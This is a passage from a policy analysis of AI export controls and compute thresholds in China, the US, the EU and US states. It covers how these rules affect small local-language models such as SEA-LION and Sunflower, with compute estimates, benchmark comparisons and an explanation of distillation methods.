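Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open releases and licensing for use abroad. If so, the process took no more than six days. The post did not name any models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a report by The Next Web republished by ChinaTechNews, adds that neither company had immediately answered Reuters' questions and that The Next Web had not verified the claim.

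*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models. Registration concerned the transfer of the technology itself. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's new weights were also available by 22 October, so open releases from large Chinese developers did not stop when registration began.

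China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on 2 November, and the ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They had asked specifically for views on the technical limits and the facilitation measures, so either could change in the final catalogue.

### American and European thresholds

The nearest American precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Caixin Global (2025), it also covered weights that companies outside the United States had developed on American chips. But it exempted published weights, because officials thought the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the threats. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the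 rule, days before companies had to comply.

The American rule used the same numerical threshold as China's compute test but would have exempted open models. A developer might have needed a licence to sell its weights privately to a foreign customer, but would not have needed one to publish the same weights for everyone. This is consistent with export law, which generally does not control published information, but it seems odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

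In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Wang (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, describes an order of 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted the order after 18 days. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, attributes the controls to the models' hacking capabilities.

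Wang notes that Anthropic's weaker models stayed available throughout. This supports the view that a government can restrict frontier models without affecting ordinary ones, at least when it names the models and one company controls access to them. However, customers abroad who depended on the two strongest models lost access without warning.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in the American and Chinese rules, but crossing it mainly adds duties. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties only below the threshold. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest the Act comes to limiting release. It must decide case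 by case, and the power covers only the EU market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. The heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. None of these duties requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. A Ugandan university that fine-tuned a covered model would not become a frontier developer under the law, because it would itself have used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

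New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have limited the release of some open models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's, and the amended law relies instead on published safety plans and incident reports.

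| Rule | Main threshold | Status | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Draft; interim registration since October 2026 | Needs a licence, almost automatic |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 FLOP | Rescinded in 2025 | None; published weights exempt |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Adds duties; Commission can order withdrawal in the EU |
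| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Adds duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | Adds duties |

None of these rules forbids the release of every model above its threshold. China's draft is the closest to a release threshold, but the ministries say they intend to allow open releases. Stricter limits, such as treaties that would prohibit training above 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, are still proposals.

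### How far below the lines small models are

The formula C ≈ 6ND shows how much room the small models have. Alibaba trained Qwen3-14B, the base of the smaller Sunflower model for Ugandan languages, on about 36 trillion tokens. The model has 14.8 billion parameters, which gives:

6 × (14.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of 10^26. The next table gives the same calculation for other models, using the sizes and token counts their developers published. The imagined team in Kano used the 8-billion-parameter model for its Hausa assistant.

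| Base model | Local model built on it | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Typhoon 2.1 (Thailand) | 4 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | 8 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 8B example | Kano team's assistant | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | 14 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% | 2.3% |
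| Qwen3-14B | Sunflower 14B (Uganda) | 36 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sunflower 32B (Uganda) | 36 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | None of the local models above | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

Every base model of a local project in the table is below 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, is above the EU's threshold but well below the American and Chinese ones. All eight models are also far below 2 trillion parameters, and the largest has about a fifth of that number.

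These rough estimates leave out later training stages, and the Gemma figures also leave out the larger models whose outputs Google used in training. The EU counts some of this additional compute, including what is used to generate artificial training text. The omissions hardly matter for a 10^26 threshold, because even Qwen3-32B would need 14 times its estimated compute to reach it. They could matter for the EU's threshold, which Qwen3-32B would exceed with 42 percent more compute.

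A small model is very unlikely to reach 10^26 by training for longer. One with 9 billion parameters, the size of a newer Sunflower preview, would need about 1,850 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. With 36 trillion tokens, a model that used all its parameters for every token would need about 460 billion parameters to reach 10^26, or 46 billion to reach 10^25.

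A lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest among the treaty proposals, would cover both base models for Sunflower and those for SEA-LION and Latam-GPT. The base models for Sahabat-AI, the smaller Typhoon and the Kano team's assistant would still fall below it. The dispute over whether a threshold would affect developing countries is therefore partly about whether to set it at 10^24 FLOP or 100 times higher, at 10^26.

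### Adaptation adds almost nothing

A much larger project than the Kano team's would still add little compute. Continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This adds a third of one percent to the base model's compute.

Sunflower's 32-billion-parameter version, for example, took about 64 chip-hours of continued pretraining on Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip can do nearly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. If the team got 40 percent of that speed, it used about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/78,000 of the compute Alibaba had used to train the base model.

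Under European guidance, a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter example, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach that, the team would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as in the 50-billion-token project. The rule concerns duties in Europe, but lawmakers elsewhere could use a similar rule to exempt ordinary adaptation while still covering someone who started a very large training run from a small base model.

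China's draft would not normally apply to the local teams, because it covers technology that leaves China. When Sunbird AI in Kampala publishes a model based on Qwen 3, it is sharing its own changes to weights that are already public. The draft also does not cover the Google, Meta and Mistral base models on which SEA-LION, Sahabat-AI, Typhoon, Latam-GPT and Sarvam-M are built. Among the local models in the previous section, only Sunflower and Sailor use Qwen.

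### Very large open models and the services that host them

Some open models already exceed China's parameter threshold. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open model at its release. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026). Yue and Lan (2026) reported in *美国大辩论，“撕裂”硅谷！* that Alibaba planned that month to release Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, as an open model.

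The draft would not make Moonshot withdraw Kimi K3, because its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence. Its ranking might also make a licence necessary, since Kimi K3 was, according to Huxiu, the first Chinese model to overtake Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard.

The compute test alone might miss such a model. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them for each token. If a model of Kimi K3's size used the same proportion, it would have about 90 billion active parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but only a sixth of 10^26. The real numbers may differ, but a separate parameter test could cover a model that falls below the compute threshold. If the final rules counted only active parameters, however, models like Kimi K3 would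 probably fall far below the 2 trillion threshold.

Few organisations in developing countries could run models of this size themselves, so the limits would affect customers of hosting companies. The present draft would most likely change nothing for Curacel. A developer would apply for a licence for its next large model, officials would grant it quickly, and hosting companies would download the published weights as before.

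Suppose instead that China later stopped granting automatic licences. Hosting companies outside China would have no new weights to load. Curacel could still buy access from the Chinese developer, because the draft does not control APIs, but its data would go to the developer's servers. Curacel could also keep using an older open model, which several hosts would still offer.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as covering overseas deployment but not API access. Intentionally or not, this favours Chinese developers' own paid services over foreign hosts that run the same models. A stricter licensing policy could therefore reduce what foreigners can download while letting the developers keep their foreign customers.

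### Tests that ignore size

Two parts of China's draft could cover small models from the first day. The first is the criterion covering models that rank in the global top ten on evaluations. The ministries would have to specify which evaluations count. If they use general tests of reasoning and coding, the top ten will be mostly very large models. But a small model can do very well on a narrow test. Sunflower outscored much larger models in translating Ugandan languages, and a small Chinese model could likewise rank among the world's best at reading medical scans or forecasting floods.

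Call volume is an odder measure of danger, because developers often send routine work to small, cheap models, and a small model can therefore process more requests than a far more capable one. A small Chinese model would meet the test simply by becoming one of the ten most used in the world. There is also no public count of calls for every model. Hosting companies and gateway operators can count only their own traffic, closed developers keep most of theirs private, and nobody can count requests to copies that people run on their own machines.

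The phrase about comparable measures adds to the uncertainty. If officials treated downloads as comparable to calls, tiny models would dominate the ranking, since they account for most downloads on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that the ministries want to control such search software, but a developer reading the draft literally couldn't be sure that a very popular small model was exempt.

The other part concerns training data. China's data laws give two classes of information special protection. "Core data" relates to national security, the main sectors of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. "Important data" is information that could endanger national security, economic stability or public health and safety if leaked or misused. Wall Street CN's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report of the announcement, lists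 large models trained on core data among the prohibited exports. Yuyuan Tantian adds that exports of models trained on important data would be restricted, and that both rules apply regardless of parameter count.

General base models such as Qwen learn mostly from general text, much of it from the public web, so this test seems unlikely to cover them unless their developers also used protected records. It is more likely to cover specialised models. A Chinese developer might train a small model for hospitals on a large set of patient records, or one for farmers on detailed soil and water surveys. If regulators had classified this data as important data, the developer would need a licence to export the model, even if it ran on a laptop, and if they had classified it as core data, the developer couldn't export the model at all.

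The ministry's spokesperson promised the automatic licence for open-sourcing AI technology in general, but did not say whether it would cover models that the draft restricts because of their data. Openly releasing such a model would seem to defeat the purpose of a data rule, because someone might be able to extract parts of the training data from the weights. Officials therefore have a stronger reason to examine these releases than the release of a large model trained on public text.

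Other entries depend on what a technology does. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict exports of agents above a set level of performance, and prohibit exports of those built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. A small model built for one of these purposes could be covered. A translation model or a crop adviser would not be, though it might be unclear whether the draft covers a general model that became good at finding vulnerabilities.

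The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, after weighing factors such as its test results, its number of parameters and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A small but very popular model could meet that threshold. If the Commission designated it, its developer would have to do more testing and reporting, but could still publish the weights, and a team outside Europe could still download them.

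## What local models lose without new base models

SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has used base models from five developers since 2024, and each change has meant repeating most of the training. If new small bases stopped appearing, projects like this would keep their current models and miss the improvement from the next base. In published comparisons, one generation improved scores by between zero and about 14 points on tests scored out of 100. Teams could make up part of the missed improvement with better local data, mainly in languages that the base handles badly.

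### How a team renews a local model

Suppose the Kano team decides that the 8-billion-parameter base model under its Hausa assistant is out of date. It tests newer base models in Hausa, on questions like those its nurses ask, and rules out any that won't fit on its graphics card. AI Singapore, the national programme that builds SEA-LION, considered similar factors in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, it chose Gemma 3 27B because the model already handled many languages, could process images and long documents, and was small enough to train and deploy efficiently.

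The team then checks the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary built mainly from English text contains whole English words but perhaps only fragments of Tamil or Khmer ones. The team can add tokens, which need parameters that the base never trained, or build a new tokenizer, which requires a complete pretraining run. AI Singapore has avoided both in recent versions of SEA-LION. Gemma 3's tokenizer worked well without changes, but the tokenizer of Nemotron 3, an NVIDIA base that AI Singapore adopted in 2026, did not. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3's tokenizer cut Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A 500-token answer would become 2,500 tokens, which takes longer to produce and costs five times as much on a service that charges by the token.

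Continued pretraining comes next, and the team has to mix its local text with other material so that the model doesn't lose what it already knows. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues report using 200 billion tokens for SEA-LION v3, with 55 percent in Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent in English and 20 percent in code. They chose these proportions through a series of trial runs of 10 billion tokens each.

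For fine-tuning, the same team used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers, about 5 million of which came from larger open models. It also combined the parameters of several related models into one, a technique called merging, which restored some of the skills that the earlier training had eroded.

Evaluation takes people as well as software. AI Singapore uses SEA-HELM, a set of tests covering seven Southeast Asian languages, and asks native speakers to judge answers in languages with few good tests. The last step is deployment, which includes compressing the model for the available hardware and making it safe for users. AI Singapore often leaves the safety work to others. On the page for its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, it warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to align it themselves.

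Much of this work carries over to the next base model. AI Singapore used the same collection of instructions, SEA-Instruct-2602, with a Qwen base model in May 2026 and with Nemotron in September. The tests, the cleaned text and the staff's experience also carry over.

The training does not carry over to a new base model. Continued pretraining changes one network's weights, and a new base has different weights and usually a different architecture. Merging the two models can't solve this, because merging normally works only between models that share an architecture. The team therefore has to repeat the continued pretraining, the fine-tuning, the compression and any safety work.

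Local text can also lose value as training data over time. AI Singapore's experiments suggested that Gemma 3's training data already included most of the good public text in widely written languages such as Indonesian, so training on text that was new to the model gave better results. Text that was never online, such as the radio transcripts and scanned schoolbooks that Sunbird AI collected for Sunflower, should keep its value longer.

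The next table adds up the cost of chip time for the main training runs of four SEA-LION models, at the $5 rental price per chip-hour assumed earlier.

| Version | Base | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 10,200 | $51,000 |
| SEA-LION v3 | Gemma 2 9B | 16,700 | $84,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3, 30B | 4,500 | $23,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3, 120B | 8,700 | $43,000 |

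The Nemotron models were cheaper to train despite their size because they are mixture-of-experts models with only 3 and 12 billion active parameters, and because the larger one's continued pretraining used only 33.5 billion tokens. These sums leave out trial runs, data collection and salaries, which probably cost far more. Tan (2025), a Singaporean minister, says in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that the national programme funding SEA-LION and a second model family costs S$70 million. A project can also be much smaller, as Sunflower was.

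### SEA-LION's changes of base

Singapore started the project in 2023. By 2024 it was building on Meta's Llama 3, and it has added or changed base models every year since.

| Version | Date | Bases |
|---|---|---|
| v2.1 | 2024 | Llama 3 8B (Meta) |
| v3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta); Gemma 2 9B (Google) |
| v4 | Late 2025 | Gemma 3 4B and 27B (Google); Qwen3 32B and smaller Qwen models (Alibaba); Apertus 8B (Swiss public institutions) |
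| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba); Gemma 4 E2B (Google) |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3, 30B and 120B (NVIDIA) |

According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, AI Singapore added Gemma 2 for its vocabulary, its grasp of language and its performance for its size. Test scores support this. Before any regional training, Gemma 2 scored 52 in Tamil on SEA-HELM's language tasks, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1.

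The move to Qwen attracted more attention. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) describes it as a switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one. Qwen3-32B already covered 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud says its joint project with AI Singapore trained the model on more than 100 billion additional tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation.

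AI Singapore still uses Google's Gemma alongside Alibaba's Qwen. Its version list shows v4 models built on both, as well as on Apertus. Montalan (2026), a team member, wrote in *Announcement_2026 05 20* that v4.5 would again use both Qwen and Gemma. Adding NVIDIA's Nemotron brought the number of suppliers to five.

These published reasons come mostly from AI Singapore and the companies whose models it chose. Those companies also gave practical help. Google provided cloud tools and engineers who nearly doubled the speed of each training step, and Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version. A team may therefore choose a base model partly because its developer offers help.

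Developers may also change base models because of fashion. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, cite research that found developers on Hugging Face use a new model intensely after its release and then quickly move to a newer one. Frequent changes of base model are therefore weak evidence that each new base is much better, and scores on a common test are stronger evidence.

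### What a newer base adds

The cleanest comparison is between two unadapted versions of the same model at the same size. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and its successor Qwen3.5-4B, released less than a year later, on the same multilingual tests. The table shows these results alongside others for newer and older models.

| Older model → newer model | Test | Older | Newer | Change |
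|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Open-ended answers, 66 languages | 67.3 | 81.1 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Translation, 66 languages | 30.5 | 36.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | General knowledge, 42 languages | 49.3 | 54.8 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics, 35 languages | 60.9 | 62.5 | +1.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B → SEA-LION v4 4B | Burmese | 15.4 | 26.2 | +10.8 |
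| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3-32B | Filipino | 57.9 | 57.7 | −0.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano → Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | SEA-HELM | 46.9 | 46.1 | −0.8 |

Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than its predecessor on all four tests, though it is no larger. The biggest gain was in open-ended answers, which GPT-4.1 graded on four qualities, including accuracy and fluency. Some of that gain probably came from Alibaba's expansion of the model's coverage from 119 languages to 201, because a model that can barely write a language scores very low in it. These results are averages, and individual languages differed widely.

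On *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), a Burmese-language benchmark, SEA-LION v4 beat v3 by 10.8 points with fewer than half the parameters. The v3 model had also received continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, whereas AI Singapore lists the small v4 model as fine-tuned only. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from changing the base model from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, though better fine-tuning examples could account for some of it.

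A newer base model doesn't always perform better in local languages. On FilBench, a leaderboard for Filipino, Qwen3-32B scored slightly below the model it replaced. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano in Filipino but 5 points lower in Tamil. Developers of base models optimise mainly for English, Chinese, coding and mathematics, and changes that improve those may not improve Tamil. A local team needs to run its own tests to know whether an upgrade is worthwhile.

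### What local training adds

Ng and colleagues trained two base models, released within weeks of each other in mid-2024, on much the same local data. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 20 points on SEA-HELM, rising from 41.5 to 61.8, and Gemma 2 9B gained about 14, rising from 55.3 to 69.4. The gap between them narrowed from about 14 points to about 8. The remaining gap shows how much the choice of base can matter even when the bases are about the same age.

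Only part of the 14-to-20-point gain came from local text. Continued pretraining alone added 6 points to Llama and 7 to Gemma when the team compared versions without fine-tuning. Much of the rest came from instructions, many of them in English or written by larger models, and from merging in models made by other developers.

| Base | Test | Before local training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
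| Llama 3.1 8B | SEA-HELM, earlier edition | 41.5 | 61.8 | +20.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SEA-HELM, earlier edition | 55.3 | 69.4 | +14.0 |
| Nemotron 3, 30B | SEA-HELM, 2026 edition | 46.9 | 51.6 | +4.7 |
| Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-HELM, 2026 edition | 49.3 | 63.4 | +14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AfriMMLU, 16 African languages | 31.7 | 34.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AfriMMLU, 16 African languages | 32.1 | 33.8 | +1.7 |
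| Gemma 3 12B | AfriMMLU, 16 African languages | 44.5 | 44.1 | −0.4 |

Scores from the two editions of SEA-HELM can't be compared because AI Singapore added Malay and Burmese and made several tasks harder. The lower scores in 2026 therefore do not mean that SEA-LION got worse. *SEA-HELM* (2025) also publishes results by language and task, which are more useful here than the average. Local training raised the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score from 5 to 31 in Burmese and from 22 to 56 in Tamil. Its score in Indonesian, which the base model already handled well, rose only from 71 to 73.

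The AfriMMLU scores are from *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which tested models before and after further training on African languages. The averages above leave out English and French. Local training helped much less on AfriMMLU's knowledge questions than on SEA-HELM, probably because models learn more about the language than about subjects like chemistry from local newspapers and web pages.

On Gemma 3 12B, gains and losses across languages nearly cancel out in the average. Training raised the score in Oromo, where the base model was weak, from 40 to 47. It lowered the score in Swahili, the base model's best African language, from 62 to 54, and in English from 78 to 71. *BURMESE-SAN* found a similar split in Burmese, where regional training raised the score of a Qwen-based SEA-LION model by 5 points and lowered that of a Gemma-based one by 1 point. The better a base model already performs in a language,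 the less further training is likely to help and the more damage it can do.

So local training helps most with neglected languages, while knowledge improves most with a new base model. The Kano team can see both effects in the Hausa scores. Further training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 33.8 to 36.5 percent. Gemma 3 12B, released about eight months after the Llama model, scored 51.0 percent without it. Part of that difference is due to size, since the Gemma model has 50 percent more parameters. But even Gemma 3 4B, which needs only half the memory, matched the original Llama model with 34.1 percent. On this test, switching to a newer base model was worth about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

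### If no new base appeared

If every developer stopped publishing new small base models, the Kano team's assistant would still translate as well in 2030 as it does now, as long as the team kept copies of the weights and the software that runs them.

The model's knowledge would become outdated, and the team would have to supply new treatment guidelines and drug names. The team could do another round of continued pretraining on recent text, or have the software look up the relevant guideline and include it with each question. Either method works on an old base model, so outdated facts are easier to fix than weak reasoning.

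The team could also keep improving its data, but with diminishing returns. Ng and colleagues published scores for each stage of their work on Gemma 2. The model scored 66.7 after fine-tuning in several languages and 69.3 after the first merge. Two more stages raised the score only to 69.4, though they improved conversation in Thai and Vietnamese. These results come from one recipe on one base model, and a large body of new text might add more. Still, a team can't expect to gain another 14 points each year from the same base.

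Without new base models, local models would keep their current abilities but fall further behind what newer bases would have made possible. If general knowledge in small models kept rising at the pace of the two Qwen versions, about 5.5 points a year, a team whose base was three years old would be about 16 points behind where it could have been. Nobody knows whether that pace would last, and the Filipino and Nemotron results show that some upgrades bring no improvement. Nurses would notice the difference most in questions that need reasoning or specialist knowledge, and least in Hausa phrasing, which depends mostly on the team's own data.

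A partial freeze is more likely than a total one, because release rules in one country or a change of strategy at one company would leave other suppliers in place. SEA-LION has moved between American, Chinese and Swiss base models without starting again, which suggests that a well-funded project could survive a partial freeze. But a project with fewer suppliers may have to accept a base model that suits its languages less well. Before local training, the larger Nemotron model scored 5 in Burmese, and AI Singapore thinks the tokenizer still limits what more Burmese and Tamil data can achieve. A team that had to use such a model because better ones were no longer published would start at a large disadvantage.

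### Training from scratch

One reply is that countries that lose access to new base models can train their own. Chip time for small models costs less than frontier developers' budgets suggest. The estimates in the table use the formula C ≈ 6ND and the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 6 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 84,000 | $0.4 million |
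| 8B example | 15 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 million | $11 million |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 4.9 million | $25 million |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about 50 times as much as adapting Llama 3.1 8B did for SEA-LION. The table covers only the final run, not the trial runs before it. Tiny Aya's developers tested their settings in many trial runs of 200 billion tokens, and each trial would use a thirtieth of the full run's compute if done with a full-size model. A national project would also need engineers who had trained a model from scratch before, and it would have to pay for training again whenever it wanted a newer model.

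Tiny Aya is the most encouraging example. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, trained it on 256 Nvidia H100 chips to cover 70 languages, including ten African languages such as Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The main training run would take about two weeks on that many chips, by the estimate above. Cohere built the tokenizer to give less common scripts a fair share of the vocabulary, which avoids the problem SEA-LION had with Nemotron.

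| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation, 66 languages | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| General knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |

Tiny Aya beat both rivals at translation and everyday answers, and its quality varied less between languages. It scored about 10 points below Qwen3.5-4B in general knowledge and mathematics. Cohere chose the tests, but it also published the ones where Tiny Aya lost. Tiny Aya would be a good substitute for a new base model from Alibaba or Google in a service that mainly translates or explains things in Hausa, but a weaker one in a service that answers difficult medical questions.

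Even this model depended on other developers' open weights. Salamanca and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's own Command A as teachers to write fine-tuning examples. A country training a model from scratch after a freeze could still use those published teachers, but they would also become outdated.

A model as small as InkubaLM, which did no better than chance on AfriMMLU, can be useful for a narrow task but can't replace a general-purpose base model.

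Most regional projects have preferred to adapt existing models rather than train their own from scratch. *OpenSeal* (2026) names SEA-LION, Sailor and SeaLLM as the notable model families for Southeast Asia, and all three adapt other developers' open weights. Singapore's S$70 million programme could cover the chip costs of training an 8-billion-parameter model, but SEA-LION still builds on other developers' base models. That choice is sensible while good base models are free, so it is weak evidence of what Singapore would do without them.

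Few poorer countries could train their own base models. India has the money and the engineers, and Sarvam, which built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model, has since trained its own models with government-subsidised computing. A university in Kano or Kampala could not afford even $400,000 of chip time, and enough text in local languages is harder to find than the money. The Kano team's 2 billion tokens of Hausa are about 1/3,000 of what Tiny Aya needed, so a Nigerian base model would still have to learn mostly from English and other languages with much more text.

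The team doesn't need its own base, though, if someone else publishes one that includes Hausa. Linåker and colleagues describe how more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries built BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on a public supercomputer with access subsidised by the French government. Swiss public institutions developed Apertus, which AI Singapore has already used as a base. At a few million dollars per model, a group of governments or a development bank could pay for a new small multilingual base every year or two. It would probably trail the best commercial ones in knowledge and reasoning, as Tiny Aya does, but many local teams could share it.

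## Whether small models can still learn from withheld large ones

Many of the best small models learned partly from larger ones, so a threshold that covers only large models could still affect small ones. The effect would probably be moderate. Withholding the weights of a large "teacher" model stops outsiders from using the most efficient kinds of distillation, but the developer can still use those methods, and outsiders can still train small models on the teacher's answers. Teams working in languages such as Hausa have the most trouble finding a good teacher model, with or without a threshold.

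### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "For a child with diarrhoea, first give". It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With only three possible words, the teacher and the student might compare like this:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| fluids | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| zinc | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| antibiotics | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities directly. Training then reduces this quantity at every position in the text:

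L = Σ p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This sum, called the forward KL divergence, is about 0.50 in the example and would be zero if the two columns were the same. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral used it to train small models with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens. A trainer who wants all those probabilities at every position has to run the teacher from its weights.

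Training on text that the teacher generates requires much less access. If the teacher generates "fluids", the student's loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and training makes "fluids" more likely. That one sample doesn't show how likely the teacher was to generate "zinc". Over many samples, "zinc" would appear three times in ten, so the student can get the same information from text, but it needs more samples.

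In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. For each token x that the student chose, the score is:

d = ln p_T(x) − ln p_S(x)

If the student wrote "antibiotics", the score would be ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about −1.6, and training would make that word less likely. "Fluids" would score about +1.1. The student gets feedback on every token of its own answers, instead of training on answers it might never have written. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which swaps teacher and student in the earlier formula. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), reverse KL trains efficiently where the teacher is confident, while forward KL better preserves the teacher's uncertainty.

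On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, though not for every possible token. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability at each step. Commercial APIs mostly return text, and at best the probabilities of a few tokens in the teacher's own answer. An outsider therefore usually needs the weights for this method too.

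Developers can also prune a large model, which means deleting its less useful parts and retraining the rest. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.5 points higher on average than one trained from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens. The comparison favors pruning because the pruned model kept much of what Llama had learned from 15 trillion tokens, but a team that can download the larger model doesn't have to pay for that earlier training.

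| Method | Access the trainer needs | Available to outsiders if the weights are withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Weights | No |
| Matching all probabilities | Weights, in practice | No |
| On-policy distillation | Weights, or a service that scores supplied text | Only if the developer sells such a service |
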